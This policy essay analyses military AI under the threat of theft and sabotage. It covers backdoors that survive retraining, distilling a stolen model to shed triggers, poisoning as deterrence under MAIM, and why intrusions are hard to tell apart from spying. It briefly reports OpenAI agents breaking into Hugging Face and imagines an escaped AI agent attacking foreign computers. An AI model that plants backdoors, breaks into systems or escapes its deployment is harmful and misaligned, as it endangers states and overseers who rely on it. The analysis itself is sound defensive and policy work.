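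### How far a careful thief can protect himself

A thief can benefit from a stolen model without trusting it completely. Soviet physicists benefited from stolen atomic secrets by checking them, and an AI thief has several ways to reduce his risk. The thief in the earlier example, who gained six months by stealing a model instead of building one, can spend some of that time on precautions. The figures below are guesses.

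| Precaution | Doubt it mostly removes | Doubt it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model on his own cases | Whether it is good enough for his work | Rare triggers | 1 month |
| Retrain the stolen copy | Whether it suits his equipment and purposes | Backdoors that survive retraining | 2 months |
| Use it only to teach a model of his own | Malicious code in the file, and most rare triggers | Errors and biases in its answers | 4 months |
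| Keep it away from critical tasks | None, but it limits the damage | All of it | Little time, but much of the model's value |

Testing takes few resources and would expose a decoy that performs badly, but it would not find a mark that the original owner is saving for wartime.

The thief adapts the model to the launchers he wants to find by retraining it on his own satellite images. This also changes some of the weaknesses that the ministry knows about, though tricks that fool one model often fool others trained from it. Backdoors can survive retraining, as the BadNets and "Sleeper Agents" experiments showed. If he both tests and retrains the copy, he uses half of his six months and still can't rule out a backdoor.

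Using the stolen model only as a teacher gives better protection. The thief chooses the questions, reads the answers and uses them to train a separate model, the student, whose base and code he controls. A backdoor with a rare trigger will usually not pass to the student, because the behaviour never appears in the answers he collects. But he needs a good base model of his own, and if he also tests the student, he has only one month left. The student will probably also be somewhat worse than the teacher.

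A state needs to trust a stolen model much less if it can check the model's answers. It can ask the model for ways to make training cheaper and test them in small experiments, or have the model write mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. A planted flaw would then waste some time but do little other harm. Code is harder to check, since it can pass every test and still contain a security hole, so the state should run the model's code on machines that hold nothing important.

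These precautions make AI theft worthwhile for a competent rival, especially one who mainly wants help with research. The precautions help least when he wants to put the model straight into a weapon, because he can't check each answer before acting on it. He could still use the stolen model to study how the ministry finds launchers, then build his own from images he has collected. That would remove nearly all the doubt about planted flaws, but it might use up most of the six months he hoped to save.

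## What doubt about AI systems does to military decisions and crises

The defence ministry can clean its network and still not know whether its launcher-spotting model is sound. A commander then has to decide whether to use it. Suppose that, compared with having analysts search the images unaided, using the model yields a benefit of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if a rival has subverted it. If the chance of subversion is *p*, the average value of using the model is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

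The audit figures given earlier put some owners below this limit and others above it.

| What the owner knows | Chance of subversion | Average value of using the model |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of intruders, one clean audit | 0.6% | +0.93 |
| Intruders found, one clean audit | 12% | −0.31 |
| Intruders found, two independent clean audits | 4% | +0.55 |
| Intruders found who had studied the audit, one clean audit | 29% | −2.2 |

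The first two owners ran the same audit and got the same clean result. The second owner had also found intruders, so it should stop using the model even if they never changed anything.

The limit also depends on the stakes. If an attack is under way and analysts are too slow to find the launchers, the benefit of a sound model might rise to 5, which would raise the limit to 33 percent. A commander could then reasonably use a model that he would refuse in peacetime. But a rival with a backdoor would probably save it for such a moment. If the loss also rises fivefold, to 50, the limit would fall back to 9 percent.

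An accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq provides some evidence that distrust changes military decisions. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) recounts that the computer of an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British jet for an enemy. The operator did not override it in time, and the jet's two crewmen died. The US Army's leaders stopped trusting the system and ordered Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but a misunderstood order led one unit to switch that mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

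Letting a person make the final decision helps less than it seems to. As Breaking Defense points out, pilots and ship captains now see the enemy mostly on screens, so someone who approves a strike using machine-selected data is not an independent check on the machine. An officer can question a launcher that the ministry's model has wrongly marked, but he won't see one that the model leaves out. Science advisers to NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, had a similar worry about nuclear command, where new technology can make the decision-maker's information unreliable.

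### When doubt prevents a war and when it starts one

A leader who distrusts his AI systems should delegate less to them and be more reluctant to fight. Suppose winning a war is worth 1 to him, losing is worth −2, and peace is worth 0. Starting a war is then better than peace only if his chance of winning is above two thirds. With sound AI his chance is 80 percent, and with subverted AI it is 20 percent. If he has no doubts, he attacks. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance of subversion, his overall chance of winning is 62 percent and he does not attack.

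Suppose he fears that the rival will attack first, which would cut his chance of winning to 30 percent. Striking first would leave him 0.14 worse off on average, while waiting and then being attacked would leave him 1.1 worse off. He should therefore strike if he thinks the rival is more than about 13 percent likely to attack. Doubt that restrains a leader who expects peace to last may not restrain him if he thinks war is coming.

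A backdoor can make waiting even more dangerous. In the earlier example of a drone that fails when it sees a certain mark, the rival paints the mark on its vehicles on the first day of a war. A state that suspects this has a reason to attack by surprise, while the vehicles are still unmarked. Breaking Defense describes a "use it or lose it" problem with cyber weapons, which stop working once the target fixes the flaws they exploit. Similarly, if the ministry starts replacing its models, the rival may want to fight before its backdoor becomes useless.

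The ministry may also mistake a malfunction for an attack. Suppose a sound model has a 5 percent chance of failing badly in any week of a crisis, and a subverted one has a 50 percent chance. After a bad failure, an owner who had put the chance of subversion at 0.6 percent should raise it to about 6 percent, which still makes bad luck the likely explanation. The ministry, starting from 12 percent, should raise it to about 58 percent, and may take the same failure for the start of a war.

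Withdrawing the model would avoid that mistake, but the ministry might then rush out a replacement with too little testing, a danger Scharre raised in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. If the replacement has more than a 12 percent chance of a fault as harmful as the suspected backdoor, keeping the old model would be better than replacing it, and using neither would be better still.

Doubt is most likely to keep the peace when both sides doubt their own AI systems and each knows that the other does too. Neither then expects to win easily or to be attacked. But a government can hardly announce that its missile-finding system may be broken. Two governments could therefore each doubt their own systems while assuming that the other's work perfectly, and each might fear a first strike that neither intends.

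If the penetrated side alone doubts its AI systems, it will probably give way in a dispute, unless it thinks that doing so will only postpone war. The intruder's confidence may also be misplaced, since the other side could have retrained the model without the intruder knowing.

The most dangerous case may be when the victim suspects nothing. Both sides then stand firm in a crisis, the intruder because it expects the victim's weapons to fail and the victim because it expects them to work. War would be less likely if the victim had more doubt about its weapons. The intruder could create that doubt by revealing the backdoor, but the victim would then remove it. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns of this incentive to misrepresent the balance of power when states hack each other's nuclear command systems.

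### Why a spy can look like an attacker

These calculations assume that the victim can estimate what its intruders intended. Buchanan (2017) explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* why this is so hard. He extends the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself frighten others, to computer networks.

A targeted cyberattack requires months of work inside the enemy's network, so a state that merely wants the option of attacking has to break in early. States also break into networks to defend themselves. Buchanan writes that after a series of Chinese intrusions, the NSA penetrated five computers that the hackers were using. It learned whom they planned to target next, including senior White House officials, and obtained the source code of their tools. American defenders used the information to block later attacks.

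If the Chinese had discovered the Americans, they would have seen only that a rival had entered their network. An intruder gathering information often needs at least as much access as one planning damage. According to Buchanan, the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and the film company Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. A government that finds intruders therefore has to guess their intent, and its guess will depend on how much it trusts the other state and how important the network is.

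Spying is harder to tell from preparation for sabotage when the target is an AI training network. A spy who wants to know how far a rival has got will look at its models, test results and plans for the next training run. A saboteur needs the same information to decide what to poison. A spy may read the testing manual only to judge how reliable the rival's systems are, but the victim will suspect him of designing a change that the tests would miss. Intact access records can help by showing whether the spy's account could change training data or only read it.

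Victims may not discover an intrusion until a crisis has started. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that security at many AI laboratories was still closer to that of a university or a start-up, which left them open to undetected compromise. If armed forces use models from such laboratories, a break-in at one of them could make a government doubt its own weapons.

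Suppose the ministry uses its launcher-spotting model to find the rival's nuclear missiles. The rival might break in to learn how to hide those missiles so that they would survive a first strike. This defensive move could make both sides safer if it convinced each that striking first was pointless. But the ministry might conclude that the rival was blinding it in preparation for launching the missiles.

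The danger is greater when the same satellites and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls this entanglement and warns that it could lead to nuclear use through miscalculation. A state might hack a communications system to win a conventional battle, and the victim might believe that it was about to lose control of its nuclear weapons. However, the Nautilus Institute emphasises that it is difficult to get remote access to nuclear command systems and control them secretly, so false alarms about such intrusions may be more common than successful ones.

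### Danzig's warning about superiority

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thinks armed forces will lose control of their new technologies even if no enemy interferes. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek military superiority, but denies that superiority brings security. He expects complex and opaque technologies to produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Emergent effects are unplanned behaviour that appears when systems interact.

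Technological superiority may deter attacks but not accidents. Rivals also soon copy new technology, and they may take less care with it. The more such systems there are, the more ways they can interact badly. Danzig concludes that seeking superiority will make loss of control more likely, but he says nobody can reliably estimate by how much, which makes his prediction hard to test.

He treats AI differently from nuclear weapons because armed forces use computers, but not nuclear weapons, to learn what is happening and decide whether to attack. A fault in an AI system can therefore affect both the weapon and the decision to fire it. Breaking Defense gives the example of a cybersecurity AI that blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid. A human would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering an attack on the wrong country.

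The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the kind of accident Danzig had in mind, though it involved no armed forces. A defence ministry that found similar intruders during a crisis would probably suspect a rival state first.

Danzig wants the United States to plan for failures in new technology rather than give it up, to design systems that recover from those failures, and to help its opponents avoid accidents. His report reproduces a checklist from the head of IARPA, the research agency that later ran the contest to find backdoors. One question on it is whether the United States would regret developing a technology if someone stole it. Another is how foreign intelligence services could misinterpret a new programme. Buchanan's argument is a reason to ask the second question about spying operations too, before a rival discovers them.

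### The case for deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the fear of sabotage as a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

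In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states would be safer if they said in advance which activities would provoke sabotage, began with limited measures and left time to negotiate. They start from the same danger as Katzke and Futerman, who expected a state losing a race to superintelligence to consider attack. Rivals would be tempted to attack with or without agreed rules, because no promise to use superintelligence peacefully would satisfy them, so the proposal is best understood as a way to make an attack less sudden.

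The threat is believable because advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground, and they depend on fragile supply chains. Most laboratories also have weak security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) outlines a possible escalation from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies.

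Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so the victim must know who attacked and still be able to strike back. MAIM requires neither, because the sabotage itself stops or delays the dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a government that fears sabotage might agree to inspections to show that its project is harmless, and that the threat of sabotage would give each side a way to enforce the agreement.

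Poisoning seems a poor way to send a warning, however. The attackers at Natanz wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own mistakes. Sabotage that looks like bad luck may delay a rival, but it won't warn the rival to stop. If the rival recognises the sabotage, it gets the warning but may also come to distrust all its models, including any that control weapons.

### Whether rivals could see enough

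Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the best-known objection. A state has to know when to sabotage, and Arnold gives four reasons why it may not know.

Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing infrastructure than its rivals. Progress can also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to notice and respond, and research takes place at too many companies and sites to watch easily all at once. Spying on a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods, so the rival will resist it and may treat it as an attack.

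A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid. Suppose also that the state's spies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about a third of alarms would be real. Arnold fears that, even with better intelligence, there could be a spiral in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to.

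Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication and inspection would improve visibility. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the race would be calm without MAIM, but it doesn't show that spies could see enough to prevent mistaken attacks before those inspections exist. MAIM would also encourage each side to prepare sabotage inside the other's networks, and the discovery of those preparations could cause the misunderstanding that Buchanan describes.

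Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from continuing its project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state loses roughly as much by giving up its project as by suffering sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend resources on protection. This is plausible, but slowing a determined rival achieves less than deterring it.

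Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and they want to treat such research as a red line. David Abecassis objects that it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls the red lines too unclear and too hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague limits can still deter, as the threat of retaliation seems to deter cyberattacks on the American power grid. But a rival could automate its research in secret,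 which would be harder to detect than a power outage.

The proposal also conflicts with the effort to make AI trustworthy. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But a state that leaves its laboratories easy to sabotage can't be sure of the models it gets from them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns, however, that if AI projects became immune to covert sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a state such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

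A state could reduce this conflict by strongly protecting the models that its forces use while leaving its largest research data centres open to inspection. This would not work if the military models came from the same laboratories that use those data centres, as they often do today.

### What rivals could promise each other

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

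Progress since then has been limited. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

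Governments can't report incidents they don't know about. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies.

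Even a working channel would help more with accidents than with tampering. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could say so before Beijing blamed the NSA. But a state that found a backdoor in its missile-finding model would have to reveal what it had found, and how, to make a convincing complaint. The accused state would deny responsibility whether it was guilty or not.

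Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had also agreed at a November meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden publicly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such commitments could stop a faulty system from starting a war by itself, but they don't protect a human decision-maker from false information.

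A promise not to tamper with each other's nuclear command or military AI would address sabotage more directly, but neither side could easily verify it. Unlike counting missiles, verification would require inspectors to show that an intelligence service had not secretly tampered with a system. They could examine the victim's models, but a clean result would not rule out a backdoor, and a strange fault might be an accident or the work of a third country. No intelligence service would let them examine its hacking operations instead. The removal of existing backdoors would be hard to verify for the same reasons, and admitting to one would show the victim how the intruders got in.

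The promise would also have to distinguish spying from preparing for sabotage, even though both need much the same access. A ban on entering the networks would be easier to apply, since any intrusion would break it. But states want to know about each other's nuclear forces too much to accept such a ban. Even if they did accept it, the victim would have to work out which state was responsible for an intrusion.

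States are most likely to refrain from tampering with a rival's systems when doing so would also endanger themselves. A state that interfered with a rival's nuclear warning system could cause the rival to launch missiles at it by mistake, so it has a reason to keep a promise not to tamper even if nobody can check. It has much less reason to spare a model that the rival uses to find its missile launchers, because that model threatens its own forces.

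States can also reduce the danger without an agreement, and the Carnegie Endowment urges them to take such unilateral steps first. A defense ministry could keep its nuclear warning systems off the network where it trains AI, and have analysts regularly search some images for launchers without the AI model. If the ministry can still find launchers with the model switched off, a commander who suspects sabotage has less reason to strike early.
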